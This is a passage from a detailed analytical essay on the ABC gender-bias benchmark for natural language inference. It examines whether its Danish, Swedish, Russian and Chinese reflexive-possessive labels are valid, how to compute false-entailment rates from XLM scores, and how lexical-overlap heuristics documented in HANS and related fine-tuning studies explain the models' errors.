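| Copenhagen, 2005–06 | 242 | 80% |
| Næstved 2005–06, born 1942–63 | 122 | 94% |
| Næstved 2005–06, born 1989–92 | 45 | 71% |

Jensen argues that using *hans* and *hendes* to refer to the subject is a general tendency of spoken Danish, not just a feature of Jutland dialect, which has long had a reputation for avoiding *sin*. Copenhagen speakers have moved away from the standard, and the youngest speakers in Næstved follow it less than the oldest. In Jensen's view, the school norm restrains this tendency but is losing some of its influence. The figures fit this explanation well, although only 45 cases come from the youngest Næstved group.

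The 23% is easy to misread. It is the probability that a speaker chooses *hans* or *hendes* when the owner is the subject. Someone who hears *hans* needs the reverse, the probability that the owner is the subject given that the speaker said *hans*:

subject uses of *hans* and *hendes* ÷ all uses of *hans* and *hendes*

The numerator is about 193 (23% of 838). The denominator also includes uses of these words for somebody else's belongings, which Jensen does not count separately. About 2,200 (48%) of the 4,578 possessives in the recordings are non-reflexive, but these include words for "their" and "its". If all 2,200 were *hans* or *hendes*, the probability would be 193 ÷ 2,393, or 8%. If half were, it would be 15%. The probability in these conversations is therefore at least 8% and may be much higher.

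It also does not carry over directly to an ABC item. In conversation, the speakers have usually been talking about some other man whom *hans* could refer to. An ABC premise has no context and mentions only the engineer. González and colleagues observe that bringing a new person into a text takes the reader some effort, and that readers may occasionally break the rule to avoid it. A Danish reader may therefore link *hans* to the engineer more often than a listener in Jensen's recordings would, but only an experiment with readers could show that.

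Studies of what Danes find acceptable agree with the recordings. Ehlers (2023), in *Number-sensitive reflexive pronouns in Danish*, reproduces maps of regional judgements of the sentence "I think that Jon is fond of his cat", where the cat is Jon's. People in western Jutland rejected *sin*, and people in most of western Denmark were fairly content with *hans*. Ehlers concludes that a fair number of speakers throughout the country accept or use the non-reflexive form. These speakers also know that others disapprove of it. Danes jokingly quote *Han tog hans hat og gik hans vej* ("He took his hat and went his way") as an example of both bad grammar and hat theft.

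These findings weaken the claim that an "entailment" answer after *hans* is always an error, but they matter less for the comparison between *hans* and *hendes*. If speakers use both words for the subject equally often, a model that has learned from them should link both to the engineer equally often, and a difference between the two still needs another explanation. Jensen found no difference between male and female speakers but did not compare *hans* with *hendes*. Ehlers describes a difference between the two words in the traditional dialect of southern Jutland, where, under German influence, people used *sin* for a male subject's belongings and could use *hendes* for a female subject's. A model trained on such speech could learn to link *hendes* to the subject more readily than *hans* without any stereotype about jobs. Little of that dialect can have reached a model's training text, so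 the effect is probably tiny.

### The reply from the written standard

The best defence of ABC's Danish labels is that the items are written sentences and written Danish has a norm. *Reflexively used pronouns in Danish* (Jensen, 2009), an English abstract of the same research, reports that schools teach the rule explicitly and that many teachers diligently correct deviations from it, at least in writing. González and colleagues did not set out to model conversation in Jutland, and people don't usually consider an English grammar test invalid because many speakers say "ain't". Their models also learned Danish from Wikipedia, where editors would probably change *hans* to *sin* where the norm requires it.

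Some indirect evidence suggests that writing follows the standard more closely than speech. Ehlers studied a related rule, that Danish *sin* cannot refer to a plural subject, and found 1,218 violations among 188,585 uses of *sin* in a corpus of written Danish, or 0.6%. A rough calculation from Jensen's figures puts the share in speech between 3% and 4%. The comparison is imperfect because Ehlers found the written cases by computer search and may have missed some. It also concerns whether *sin* refers to one owner or several, not the choice between *sin* and *hans*.

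The defence has limits even for Danish. The official spelling dictionary that Jensen consulted lists *sin* only as a pronoun, so the norm comes from grammar books, usage guides and teachers. A model trained on web forums and chat learns from a good deal of uncorrected writing. An NLI label is also supposed to record what a reader would ordinarily conclude. A reader from Vinderup who writes *hans* about the engineer's own glasses may well read the word the same way, whatever the usage guide recommends.

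It seems reasonable, then, to keep the Danish labels as a test of whether a model follows the written standard, though "unambiguous" is too strong a word for them.

### Swedish and Russian

Swedish contrasts *sin* with *hans* (his) and *hennes* (her), much as Danish does. Vikner notes that Swedish *sin*, unlike Danish *sin*, can also refer to a plural subject, but this does not matter for ABC. Speakers again vary on infinitives. Lundquist's *On inter-individual variation and mid-distance binding in Swedish* reports that most Swedish speakers let *sin* inside certain infinitive clauses refer to the subject of the main clause, but not *sig* ("himself" or "herself"). Some speakers accept both.

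None of this variation affects ABC's simple clauses. The Swedish Winogender project gives some independent support for the Swedish rule in those clauses. It reworded sentences with *hans* and *hennes* partly because grammar had often already ruled out the subject as the antecedent. This is expert judgement, though, and there seems to be no count of Swedish speech comparable to Jensen's. Jutland usage is no reason to doubt the Swedish labels, but the Danish case shows that a standard rule can coexist with a great deal of contrary usage.

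Russian has a reflexive possessive, *svoj*, and gendered possessives, *ego* (his) and *ee* (her). *understanding the nature of 'self'* gives the standard account, in which *svoj* needs an antecedent (the expression it refers back to) that is close by and higher in the structure of the sentence, but there are exceptions. Buzanov, Toldova and colleagues, in *Non-canonical constructions with reflexive possessives in Russian*, report that many linguists divide *svoj* into two words, a reflexive possessive and an ordinary adjective, and that some uses are hard to assign to either. They examine sentences in which the owner follows the preposition *u* ("at"), the usual Russian way of saying that somebody has something. ABC uses transitive verbs with the occupation as subject, so it avoids such sentences.

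These accounts explain what *svoj* requires, but ABC's errors depend on what *ego* and *ee* exclude. Even if *svoj* must refer to the subject, it does not follow that *ego* cannot. In *Agreeing to bind*, Reuland and Zubkov describe "apparent irregularities" in how consistently reflexives refer to subjects and in how consistently reflexives and ordinary pronouns exclude each other, including within a single clause. They argue that a single analysis can explain these patterns. The standard rule probably holds for most ABC sentences, but this is somewhat less certain than for written Danish, because none of the Russian evidence here is as explicit as Vikner's paired examples.

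González and colleagues also list Slavic languages among those with this contrast, but Czech shows that belonging to the family is poor evidence that a language has it. *Distributivity and person constrain reflexives*, an experimental study of Czech, starts from the premise that speakers can often use either a reflexive or a non-reflexive possessive to refer to the subject of the same clause. Anyone building an ABC-style test in Czech would need evidence about Czech readers before assigning labels.

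### Mandarin appears to lack the rule

The Chinese items contrast *zìjǐ de* ("self's") with *tā de* ("his" or "her"). A University of Potsdam questionnaire compares languages on whether the possessor of an object can be the same person as the subject. Its model sentence is "I believe that the doctor killed his patient", where "his" refers to the doctor. For Standard Mandarin, it lists a personal pronoun as a possible form. The clause after "that" has almost the same structure as an ABC premise, with an occupation, a transitive verb and a possessed object. If the entry is right, *tā de* can refer to the subject, and no grammatical rule supports the Chinese labels.

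A single entry in a questionnaire could be mistaken. The Czech entry is probably incomplete, since it lists only the reflexive, but that is the opposite mistake, omitting a possibility that speakers have. Other evidence fits the Mandarin entry. The linguist Yan Huang argues that in languages such as Chinese, Japanese and Korean, pragmatics (what a hearer infers from context) explains much of what linguists attribute to grammar in European languages. Linguists also often liken Mandarin *tā* to English "him" and "her". English grammar keeps "him" from meaning John in "John criticised him", but "his" can easily mean John's in "John criticised his children".

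*Probabilistic Listener*, by Zhao, Dillon and Xiang, reports that 71% of the pronouns in possessor position in a 16.5-billion-token corpus of Chinese web text were *zìjǐ* and 28% were *tā*. The count is suggestive because it shows that *tā de* is common, but it does not settle the matter because it does not record whom *tā de* referred to. The researchers also asked about 45 people to interpret *tā* in test sentences, which is close to the evidence that ABC needs, but they report the results only for *zìjǐ*.

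The Chinese items with *tā de* are probably ambiguous in the same way as the English sentence "the engineer takes his glasses from the desk". González and colleagues designed ABC to avoid this ambiguity. The answer "entailment" fits the reading in which the engineer owns the glasses. Nothing in the sentence confirms that reading, but many people would also choose it when no other person is mentioned. The written standard does not settle the question, because it seems to permit both readings. Researchers can still use the Chinese items to test whether a model treats "his" and "her" differently, but not to show that it has broken a rule of grammar.

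The correct answer is clearer for the Chinese reflexive items. An ABC premise has one clause and one person, so the engineer is the obvious owner. *Zìjǐ* is ambiguous, however, in sentences with two clauses. In sentences such as "Hong says that Ming always confuses *zìjǐ*", Zhao and colleagues' participants chose the nearer person, Ming, 59% of the time on average, and the share who chose the more distant person ranged from 9% to 88% depending on the sentence.

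González and colleagues write that translation systems rarely produced the reflexive because simplified Chinese "does not include the reflexive pronoun". This is puzzling, because simplified Chinese is the script of mainland China, and Zhao and colleagues wrote their test sentences in it, using *zìjǐ* in phrases such as "lost *zìjǐ*'s documents" and "cleaned *zìjǐ*'s room". The remark is another reason to want a second opinion on the Chinese part of the dataset, though it does not directly affect the labels.

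### Do both sentences describe the same situation?

Even a perfectly strict rule about *hans* would show only that the glasses in the premise are not the engineer's. Choosing a label also requires deciding whether the hypothesis is about the same glasses. In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) call the convention that premise and hypothesis describe the same situation "reference determinacy". In an SNLI pair they quote, the premise describes a race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators chose "contradiction", which makes sense only if both sentences are about the same road.

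ABC's labels follow this convention only in part. The engineer in the hypothesis must be the one in the premise, or even the items with *sine* would not be entailments. But the label "neutral" after *hans* allows the glasses to be a different pair. The tested models had learned from English pairs labelled under the full convention, so "contradiction" would be a sensible answer. That is a good reason to count only "entailment" as an error.

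Chen and colleagues show that models readily learn this assumption. They built RefNLI, a set of 1,143 pairs, by matching factual claims with Wikipedia sentences that were mostly about something else, and labelled the pairs themselves. They then trained T5, a general-purpose language model from Google, on MultiNLI alone. It found nearly all the real contradictions, but only 11% of the pairs it labelled as contradictions were real ones. The rate would be less extreme in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues drew the pairs from those that another NLI model had already labelled "entailment" or "contradiction".

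Chen and colleagues also needed a fourth label, "ambiguous", for pairs whose label depends on who or what an expression refers to. In one pair, the claim is that Sabbir Khan made his directorial debut in 2001, and the Wikipedia sentence is that "he" made his directorial debut in 2009. The sentence contradicts the claim if "he" is Khan and is irrelevant to it otherwise. They gave this label to 135 pairs and do not expect NLI models to do well on them.

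The same label would suit some ABC items better than "neutral". Some readers accept *hans* as referring to the subject, and for them the premise has one reading that entails the hypothesis and another that does not. If the Potsdam entry is right, the same is true of *tā de* for all readers. In these cases, scoring "entailment" as an error penalises a model for its choice of reading. Chen and colleagues found that human annotators disagree more about pairs for which they cannot safely assume a shared context, so their votes on such items would probably be split.

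### What human labels would add

Native speakers checked whether ABC's templates and samples of its sentences were correct, but this could not validate the labels. *Ingeniøren tager hans briller fra skrivebordet* is correct Danish if the glasses belong to another man, so a native speaker would approve it without revealing how they first understood it. Rudinger and colleagues, by contrast, collected ten judgements on each Winogender sentence.

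In a Mandarin study, Zhao and colleagues showed participants a sentence in which someone holds a child, asked whose child it was, and had them answer by clicking on a picture of a person. A Danish version could show the engineer and an unnamed man or woman and ask whose glasses are on the desk, without mentioning grammar. This would be better than asking Danes directly whether *hans* can refer to the engineer, which would mostly test what they remember from school. Each participant should see only one version of a sentence, since seeing *sine*, *hans* and *hendes* side by side would reveal the purpose. The sample would need people from both Jutland and Copenhagen. A separate group could give ordinary NLI labels to the full pairs.

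The answers would provide a baseline for the models. If 20% of readers took the glasses after *hans* to be the engineer's, a model that answered "entailment" on 20% of those items would roughly match human readers, and only the excess above that rate would need explaining. The NLI labels would also show whether readers prefer "neutral" or "contradiction" for the remaining cases.

Such a study would matter most for the comparison by gender. If Danish readers break the rule more readily when the possessive matches the gender they expect for the occupation, a model with the same pattern has reproduced a human bias, and comparing the sizes of the two effects would show whether the model exaggerates it. If readers treat *hans* and *hendes* alike for every occupation, a difference in the model cannot come from how people ordinarily understand these sentences.

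## How often models wrongly answer "entailment"

In 2020, González and colleagues ran the ABC inference items on two versions of XLM, Lample and Conneau's multilingual model. They used XLM-15, which covers the 15 languages of XNLI, for Russian and Chinese. They used XLM-100, which covers 100 languages, for Danish and Swedish because XNLI doesn't include them. They trained both pretrained models further (fine-tuned them) on English NLI pairs only.

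| Language | Model | ABC score | XNLI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | XLM-100 | 0.380 | No test set |
| Russian | XLM-15 | 0.370 | 0.736 |
| Swedish | XLM-100 | 0.362 | No test set |
| Chinese | XLM-15 | 0.330 | 0.742 |

The XNLI scores are within about two points of those that Lample and Conneau reported for Russian and Chinese. The fine-tuning therefore worked, and the low ABC scores in these languages are not due to a failure to learn NLI. There is no such check for Danish and Swedish. The closest substitute is *How Conservative are Language Models?* (Brandl, Cui and Søgaard, 2022), which tested two other multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on 2,339 translated MultiNLI pairs containing pronouns. After training in English, mBERT scored 71% in Danish and 72% in Swedish, and XLM-R scored 80% and 79%. English training evidently can carry over to both languages, but these results do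 not show how well it did so in XLM-100.

All four ABC scores are close to one third, the score for always answering "entailment", and the Chinese score is slightly below it. Never answering "entailment" would have scored two thirds. On XNLI, by contrast, the Russian and Chinese models scored about twice what they would have by always giving the same answer.

### From the overall score to the false-entailment rate

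The false-entailment rate is the share of items without entailment that a model labels as entailment. In ABC, those are the anti-reflexive items, such as the ones with *hans* and *hendes*:

*F* = anti-reflexive items labelled "entailment" ÷ all anti-reflexive items

Let *R* be the share of reflexive items that the model correctly labels "entailment". Reflexive items make up one third of the set, so if the ABC score is accuracy over all three possessives, and either "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as correct after an anti-reflexive one, then:

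accuracy = ⅓ × *R* + ⅔ × (1 − *F*)

If the Danish model labelled every reflexive item correctly, those items contributed 0.333 to its score of 0.380, and the anti-reflexive items contributed the remaining 0.047. The most they could have contributed is 0.667, so the model would have got 7% of them right, a false-entailment rate of 93%. The same calculation gives 5.5% right in Russian and 4.3% in Swedish.

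An *R* of 100% is an assumption that the overall score cannot confirm. If *R* was lower, *F* was lower too, because the same overall score would then require more correct answers on the anti-reflexive items. But *F* has a natural lower bound, which is its value for a model that ignores the possessive. Such a model would answer "entailment" equally often after all three possessives, so *R* would equal *F*, and the formula would give *F* = 2 − 3 × accuracy, or 86% for Danish.

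| Language | *F* if the possessive makes no difference | *F* if every reflexive item is right | Largest possible gap between *R* and *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 86.0% | 93.0% | 7.0 points |
| Russian | 89.0% | 94.5% | 5.5 points |
| Swedish | 91.4% | 95.7% | 4.3 points |

A rate could be lower than the one in the first column only if the model had the rule backwards and answered "entailment" less often after *sine* than after *hans*. That is possible but unlikely, at least as a large effect. The last column is more informative, because it shows that replacing a reflexive possessive with an anti-reflexive one lowered the Danish model's rate of "entailment" answers by at most seven points. The rate for a model that followed the rule would have dropped from 100% to zero.

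The Chinese score does not fit in the table. Even if the model had labelled every anti-reflexive item "entailment", it could have got at most 99% of the reflexive items right, since 100% would have brought its score up to 0.333. The model must therefore have answered "entailment" at least about one percentage point less often after *zìjǐ de* than after *tā de*. This small difference is in the wrong direction, but it is weak evidence about the model's grasp of grammar, because *tā de* can probably refer to the subject, which would make "entailment" a defensible answer.

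The scores also can't be used to rank the languages. The Danish and Swedish scores differ by 0.018, or about 246 items, which is fewer than the 360 produced by a single template. If the Danish model got every reflexive item right, it also got about 638 anti-reflexive items right, fewer than the 720 in three templates. A model that answered "entailment" throughout 35 templates and handled the other three almost perfectly would have the same score as one that applied the rule occasionally in every template. Results for each template would distinguish the two.

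### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

Unlike scores as low as these, a score in the middle of the scale is open to many interpretations. Here are two invented models, each tested on 100 reflexive and 200 anti-reflexive items.

| Model A | "Entailment" | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive items | 10 | 90 |
| Anti-reflexive items | 10 | 190 |

| Model B | "Entailment" | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
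| Reflexive items | 100 | 0 |
| Anti-reflexive items | 100 | 100 |

Both models get 200 of the 300 items right (67%). Model A almost never answers "entailment", whatever the possessive. Model B always answers "entailment" after a reflexive but only half the time after an anti-reflexive, so it has learned much of the distinction.

The false-entailment rate alone would point the wrong way, since it is 5% for model A and 50% for model B. Someone checking summaries for unsupported claims might even prefer model A, until it rejected nine out of ten claims that the source did support. The rate needs *R* beside it. Subtracting one from the other gives a simple measure of how much the possessive matters to the model, which is 5 points for model A and 50 for model B. (Statisticians know this difference as Youden's index.)

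The Matthews correlation does a similar job in a single number. With *a* and *b* for the top row of such a table and *c* and *d* for the bottom row, it is:

(*ad* − *bc*) ÷ √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

The score is 1 for a model with no errors and, by convention, 0 for one that always gives the same answer. Model A gets 0.09 and model B gets 0.50. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), a collection of English language-understanding tests, uses this score for a broad set of NLI items, with "neutral" and "contradiction" merged into "not entailment". On that set BERT got 0.23 and people got about 0.77. The Danish ABC model could have reached at most 0.16.

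### Changing only the possessive

Overall rates still conceal whether a model changes its answer to a particular sentence. ABC allows a more direct test, because each of the 4,560 sentences in a language comes with all three possessives and everything else stays the same. The Danish version has two kinds of comparison:

| Change in the premise | Correct response | A model that always answers "entailment" |
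|---|---|---|
| *sine* to *hans* or *hendes* | The answer changes from "entailment" to something else | Fails every time |
| *hans* to *hendes* | The answer does not change from right to wrong, or the reverse | Passes every time |

A paired count can show changes that cancel out in the averages. Suppose a model has a false-entailment rate of 90% for both *hans* and *hendes*, so that it avoids the error in 456 sentences with each word. If these are the same 456 sentences, swapping the words doesn't affect which answers are right, but if the two sets don't overlap, the swap changes whether the answer is right in 912 sentences, a fifth of the total. Whether such changes favour one gender depends on their direction.

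Researchers have mostly used the comparison in which the answer should stay the same. For the NLI version of Winogender, Wang and colleagues compute gender parity over pairs of items, one with a masculine and one with a feminine pronoun. They warn that a high score is "meaningless unless accompanied by high accuracy", and their own results show why:

| System | Gender parity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
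| Always the same answer | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| BERT | 97.8% | 51.7% |
| BERT with extra training on MultiNLI | 99.4% | 51.4% |
| People (estimate) | 99.3% | 99.7% |

Judged by parity alone, BERT with extra training looks as fair as people, but its accuracy is barely above chance. The Swedish models that Berdicevskis and colleagues tested in 2023 had the same problem. They were trained on about 393,000 MultiNLI pairs machine-translated into Swedish, so training in the language of the test did not by itself prevent models from giving nearly the same answer every time.

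On the English items, *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (2022) found that the larger models in each family it tested had both higher accuracy and higher parity. Constant answers can't explain this, because they would keep accuracy at 50%. But part of the rise in parity follows from the rise in accuracy, because both versions of a Winogender item have the same correct label. Whenever a model answers them differently, one answer is wrong, so a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to treat the pronouns differently.

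ABC has an advantage over Winogender's gender pairs here because changing *sine* to *hans* should change the answer, so a model cannot pass both comparisons by giving one answer throughout. The strictest score would be the share of sentences for which a model gets all three possessives right, and any constant answer would score zero. For the Danish model, this score was at most 7%, if the model labelled all the reflexive items correctly.

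But models also change their answers for no good reason. Brandl and colleagues replaced gendered pronouns in their pairs with gender-neutral ones, such as *hen* in Swedish and singular *de* ("they") or the new pronoun *høn* in Danish. With *de*, mBERT's accuracy in Danish went from 71.15% to 71.24%, a net gain of about two items. In every comparison, however, more labels changed than the difference in accuracy implied, because some answers became right while others became wrong. When they instead kept the original pronouns and replaced full stops with exclamation marks, the scores moved by a similar amount. Only *høn* stood out, lowering XLM-R's accuracy in Danish by 4.7 points, or about 110 items.

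If a model changes some answers when a full stop becomes an exclamation mark, part of any gap in gender parity may be ordinary instability. Wang and colleagues' claim in SuperGLUE that a poor parity score is clear evidence of gender bias, since only the pronoun has changed, therefore looks a little strong. A paired test on ABC should include a harmless edit, such as different punctuation, and count only the changes beyond that baseline as an effect of the pronoun. This argument is weaker for large effects, and it does not excuse a model's failure to respond to *sine* and *hans*.

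Brandl and colleagues think that most NLI decisions probably don't depend much on individual pronouns. A model that ignores pronouns can therefore be right most of the time on ordinary pairs, but it fails on ABC.

### Later tests

Nobody appears to have published results for the ABC inference items on a newer model, including any of the large language models now in general use. The scores above come from two XLM models in 2020, so they don't show how a current system would do. The dataset has a public code repository, so testing a newer model would be easy, but its training data may include the sentences. Writing new templates would guard against that.

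Besides the coreference test, GenDa Lens' *Investigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* describes a test that uses the Danish sentences to measure perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a sentence lower probability. It computes the perplexity of each sentence with *sit*, *hans* and *hendes*, and compares the masculine and feminine versions. The documentation explains the method but gives no results for any model, and such results could not be converted into false-entailment rates. A model might assign *hans* a low probability after "the accountant" and still answer "entailment" when the hypothesis is that the credit card is the accountant's.

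Newer studies of reflexives mostly use sentences with more than one grammatical reading. *Language Models at the Syntax-Semantics Interface* (2025) tests language models on 240 Chinese sentences with *zìjǐ*, some generated or written by linguists and others taken from a corpus. Many have the form "She knows that he is reflecting on *zìjǐ*", and one aim is to see whether models and people prefer the nearer or the more distant person as the referent when both are acceptable. *Clause-Internal or Clause-External?* (2026) similarly tests large language models' preferences on 100 Turkish sentences of the type "Ali saw that Fatma watched self". Half use the reflexive *kendi* and half use *kendisi*, and in all of them "self" can refer to either person. Such items show which reading a model prefers, but they cannot yield a false-entailment rate because neither reading is an error.

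The closest evidence on whether recent models wrongly answer "entailment" is therefore Sun and colleagues' English test, on which GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 still made many errors. Those errors are a good reason to run ABC on current models, but we can't use them to predict the scores, because none of the English items depends on knowing what *hans* excludes.

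## Why models answer "entailment" too often

González and colleagues attribute their models' very poor scores on premises with *hans*, *hendes* and their counterparts partly to gender bias. Lexical overlap could account for most of the errors without gender bias. Each ABC hypothesis repeats nearly every word of its premise, and models trained on MultiNLI tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share most of their words.

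The table compares the Danish hypothesis *Ingeniørens briller tages fra skrivebordet* with the premise *Ingeniøren tager hans briller fra skrivebordet*:

| Hypothesis word | Match in the premise |
|---|---|
| *Ingeniørens* ("the engineer's") | *Ingeniøren*, without the final *-s* |
| *briller* ("glasses") | Identical |
| *tages* ("are taken") | *tager*, with a different ending |
| *fra* ("from") | Identical |
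| *skrivebordet* ("the desk") | Identical |

Three of the hypothesis's five words are identical to words in the premise, and the other two differ only in their endings. The only premise word without a match is *hans*, which alone determines the label. A model that only checked each hypothesis word against the premise would match all five and never use *hans*.

The overlap is about as high in Russian and Swedish. It is lowest in Chinese, because the verb changes and there are two extra grammatical words. If overlap alone caused the errors, the Chinese model should have made the fewest, but it had the lowest score of the four. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because *tā de* can probably refer to the engineer anyway.

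Models probably answer "entailment" too often because of how crowd workers write. Zhou and Bansal (2020) point out in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases* that a worker who has to produce an entailed sentence is likely to keep most of the premise's words. Word overlap then predicts the entailment label in the training data, so models can use it as a shortcut.

### From 88 sentences to HANS

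McCoy and Linzen (2018), in *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, tested one version of this shortcut, the assumption that a sentence entails any unbroken stretch of its own words. The assumption is usually right, as when "John likes Baltimore a lot" entails "John likes Baltimore". It fails for "The Knights believed the story was awful", which does not entail "The Knights believed the story". McCoy and Linzen suspected that crowd workers who were asked for a false statement would rarely write a pair like this, so the training data would not contain any. They generated 200 such pairs, showed each to three workers, and kept the 88 that two workers found sensible and judged not to be entailments.

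Five neural networks that scored between 61% and 75% on MultiNLI scored between 3% and 24% on these pairs, where guessing would have given 50%. Even the correct answers were mostly luck, since most came on pairs whose premise contained a negation word that the hypothesis lacked, as in "They heard the tapes are of no importance". When McCoy and Linzen deleted the negation words, which did not affect the correct label, the best network's score fell to 3%. ABC's few correct answers may also be luck, since they could come from a handful of templates that contain an unusual word.

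McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, expanded the idea into a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It covers three assumptions, each a special case of the one above it in this table:

| A premise entails... | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence built from its words (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
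| any unbroken stretch of its words (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| any complete phrase or clause inside it (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

For each assumption, the researchers wrote five templates in which it leads to the right answer and five in which it leads to the wrong one. With 1,000 items per template, HANS has 30,000 items, half of them entailments. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any order, to avoid hypotheses such as "The book read the student", which a model could reject as absurd. They also chose verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI in every construction the test needs. As in ABC, "neutral" and "contradiction" are both scored as "not entailment".

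They tested four models after training on MultiNLI. The table gives the false-entailment rate for each assumption:

| Model | MultiNLI accuracy | Entailments recognised | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention (ignores word order) | 72% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| SPINN (uses a grammatical analysis) | 67% | 95% | 98% | 94% | 89% |
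| BERT | 84% | 97% | 84% | 96% | 84% |

BERT did best on HANS, but it answered "entailment" on 88% of the non-entailed items, only nine percentage points less than on the entailed items. The Danish ABC model's rates of answering "entailment" on reflexive and anti-reflexive items differed by at most seven points. HANS contains no gendered pronouns, so a model can produce ABC's pattern of errors without any gender bias.

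The items are harder than they look. Crowd workers got only 76% right, even after the researchers excluded more than half of them for failing simple control questions, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and the other items (77%), so overlap does not seem to have misled them.

McCoy and colleagues also searched MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs for hypotheses made up entirely of words from the premise. They found 2,158 that were entailments and 261 that were not. In 133 of the 261, the premise had a negation word that the hypothesis lacked, so a model could label those correctly by learning that a missing "not" points to contradiction. That leaves 128 pairs, about one in every 3,000 training pairs, from which a model could learn that a premise can contain every word of a hypothesis without entailing it.

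BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, since in other tests it had made verbs agree with their subjects. It still got 0% on items that swap the two ("The doctor saw the lawyer", "The lawyer saw the doctor"). The researchers conclude that BERT had not learned from MultiNLI how this distinction matters for inference. The XLM models may likewise have been able to distinguish *sin* from *hans* without having learned how the difference matters for inference.

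Applying this evidence to ABC involves some guesswork, because HANS is in English and González and colleagues do not report HANS scores for their models. Overlap also predicts a high error rate after both *hans* and *hendes*, but it cannot explain a difference between them, because neither word has a match in the hypothesis.

### One hundred training runs

The HANS figures for BERT come from a single training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, repeated the training 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT and used the same MultiNLI pairs. The runs differed only in the order of the pairs and the random starting values of the small classifier on top.

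| Accuracy over 100 runs | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, non-entailed lexical-overlap items | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Of these, passive premise turned active | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The MultiNLI scores lie within 1.2 points of each other, and two runs gave the same label to 93% of examples on average. A developer could not determine from those scores whether a given run could distinguish who visited whom. The earlier finding that BERT scored 0% on swapped subjects and objects was correct for that run, but another run might have scored 66%.

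*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) divides the 100 runs into "generalizing" models, which use syntax, and "heuristic" models, which behave much as if word order did not matter. It cites evidence that the two groups also occupy separate regions in the space of possible network weights. If so, an average over runs can fail to match any actual model, so researchers should publish the individual scores as well.

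González and colleagues seem to have fine-tuned each of their two XLM models only once. If so, the four ABC scores come from just two training runs. Repeating the runs might change the scores a lot, as with the swapped subjects, or hardly at all, as with the passives. Any small difference between *hans* and *hendes* could also reverse if the training data were in a different order.

### Fine-tuning on a few challenge items

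A low challenge score does not show whether the model could have learned the distinction from better training data. To find out, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019, *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*) proposed taking a model trained on the original data, fine-tuning it on a small number of challenge items, and testing it on unseen items from both datasets.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The challenge score rises and the original score holds | The original training data lacked such examples |
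| Neither score changes much | The model has difficulty learning the phenomenon |
| The original score falls | The two datasets conflict, for example in how often each label occurs |

One test lowers the overlap between premise and hypothesis by adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis. The label stays the same, but the lower overlap makes models less likely to answer "entailment". After fine-tuning on only 100 of these items, ESIM closed more than 90% of the gap between its challenge score and its original score, and its original score stayed high. This suggests that the problem comes from the training data. Fine-tuning barely helped with misspelled words, however.

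However, a model can master a challenge set quickly without learning the skill it is meant to test. ESIM also needed only 100 items to master a test of numerical reasoning, though its score on the original test data fell. Liu and colleagues then found that three simple rules are enough to answer more than 80% of the numerical test correctly. For instance, 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral.

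*Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) examined this problem by making the added training items differ from the test items in controlled ways. One of its two topics was the alternation between "lend Italy some land" and "lend some land to Italy". A typical false hypothesis drops the thing lent, leaving the claim that the allies have promised "to lend Italy". BERT trained on MultiNLI got 99.92% of the entailed items right but only 2.25% of the contradictions, which Rozen and colleagues attributed to the high overlap between premise and hypothesis. Fine-tuning on up to 4,000 items raised accuracy on the contradictions to about 90% and lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by about two points.

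How well the improvement generalised depended on how varied the added items were. BERT coped well with verbs it had not seen in fine-tuning, but it did worse on long, complex sentences when it had trained on short, simple ones than when it had trained on complex ones. With numbers, the second topic, BERT instead transferred well between simple and complex sentences, but when it had trained on numbers from 30 to 49, it stayed below 70% on other ranges even after 20,000 examples. Rozen and colleagues concluded that BERT had mostly memorised pairs of numbers, whereas Liu and colleagues' test had suggested that the numerical failure came from a gap in the training data.

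The HANS researchers had the same problem on a larger scale. When they added 30,000 HANS-like items to MultiNLI, BERT scored 100% on all six parts of HANS. When they withheld some templates from the added items, BERT still did well on sentences opening with adverbs such as "probably" and "certainly", but scored 0% on entailed passives. The added items still included many passives that were not entailments, so BERT may have learned that a passive premise means "not entailment".

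Zhou and Bansal had less success, even though they withheld nothing. They added between 500 and 50,000 examples that contradicted the shortcut, including repeated copies of existing MultiNLI pairs with high overlap and no entailment. This reduced the models' reliance on overlap only slightly, perhaps partly because the models were of an older kind than BERT.

Fine-tuning on ABC would invite a similar false success. In its items, *sine* always goes with "entailment" and *hans* never does, so a model could learn two keywords and no grammar. The added items should therefore include some in which the possessive and the label come apart:

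- *Ingeniøren tager hans briller fra skrivebordet* entails *Brillerne tages fra skrivebordet* ("The glasses are taken from the desk"), whoever owns them.
- The same premise with *sine* does not entail that the engineer's glasses are taken from a chair.

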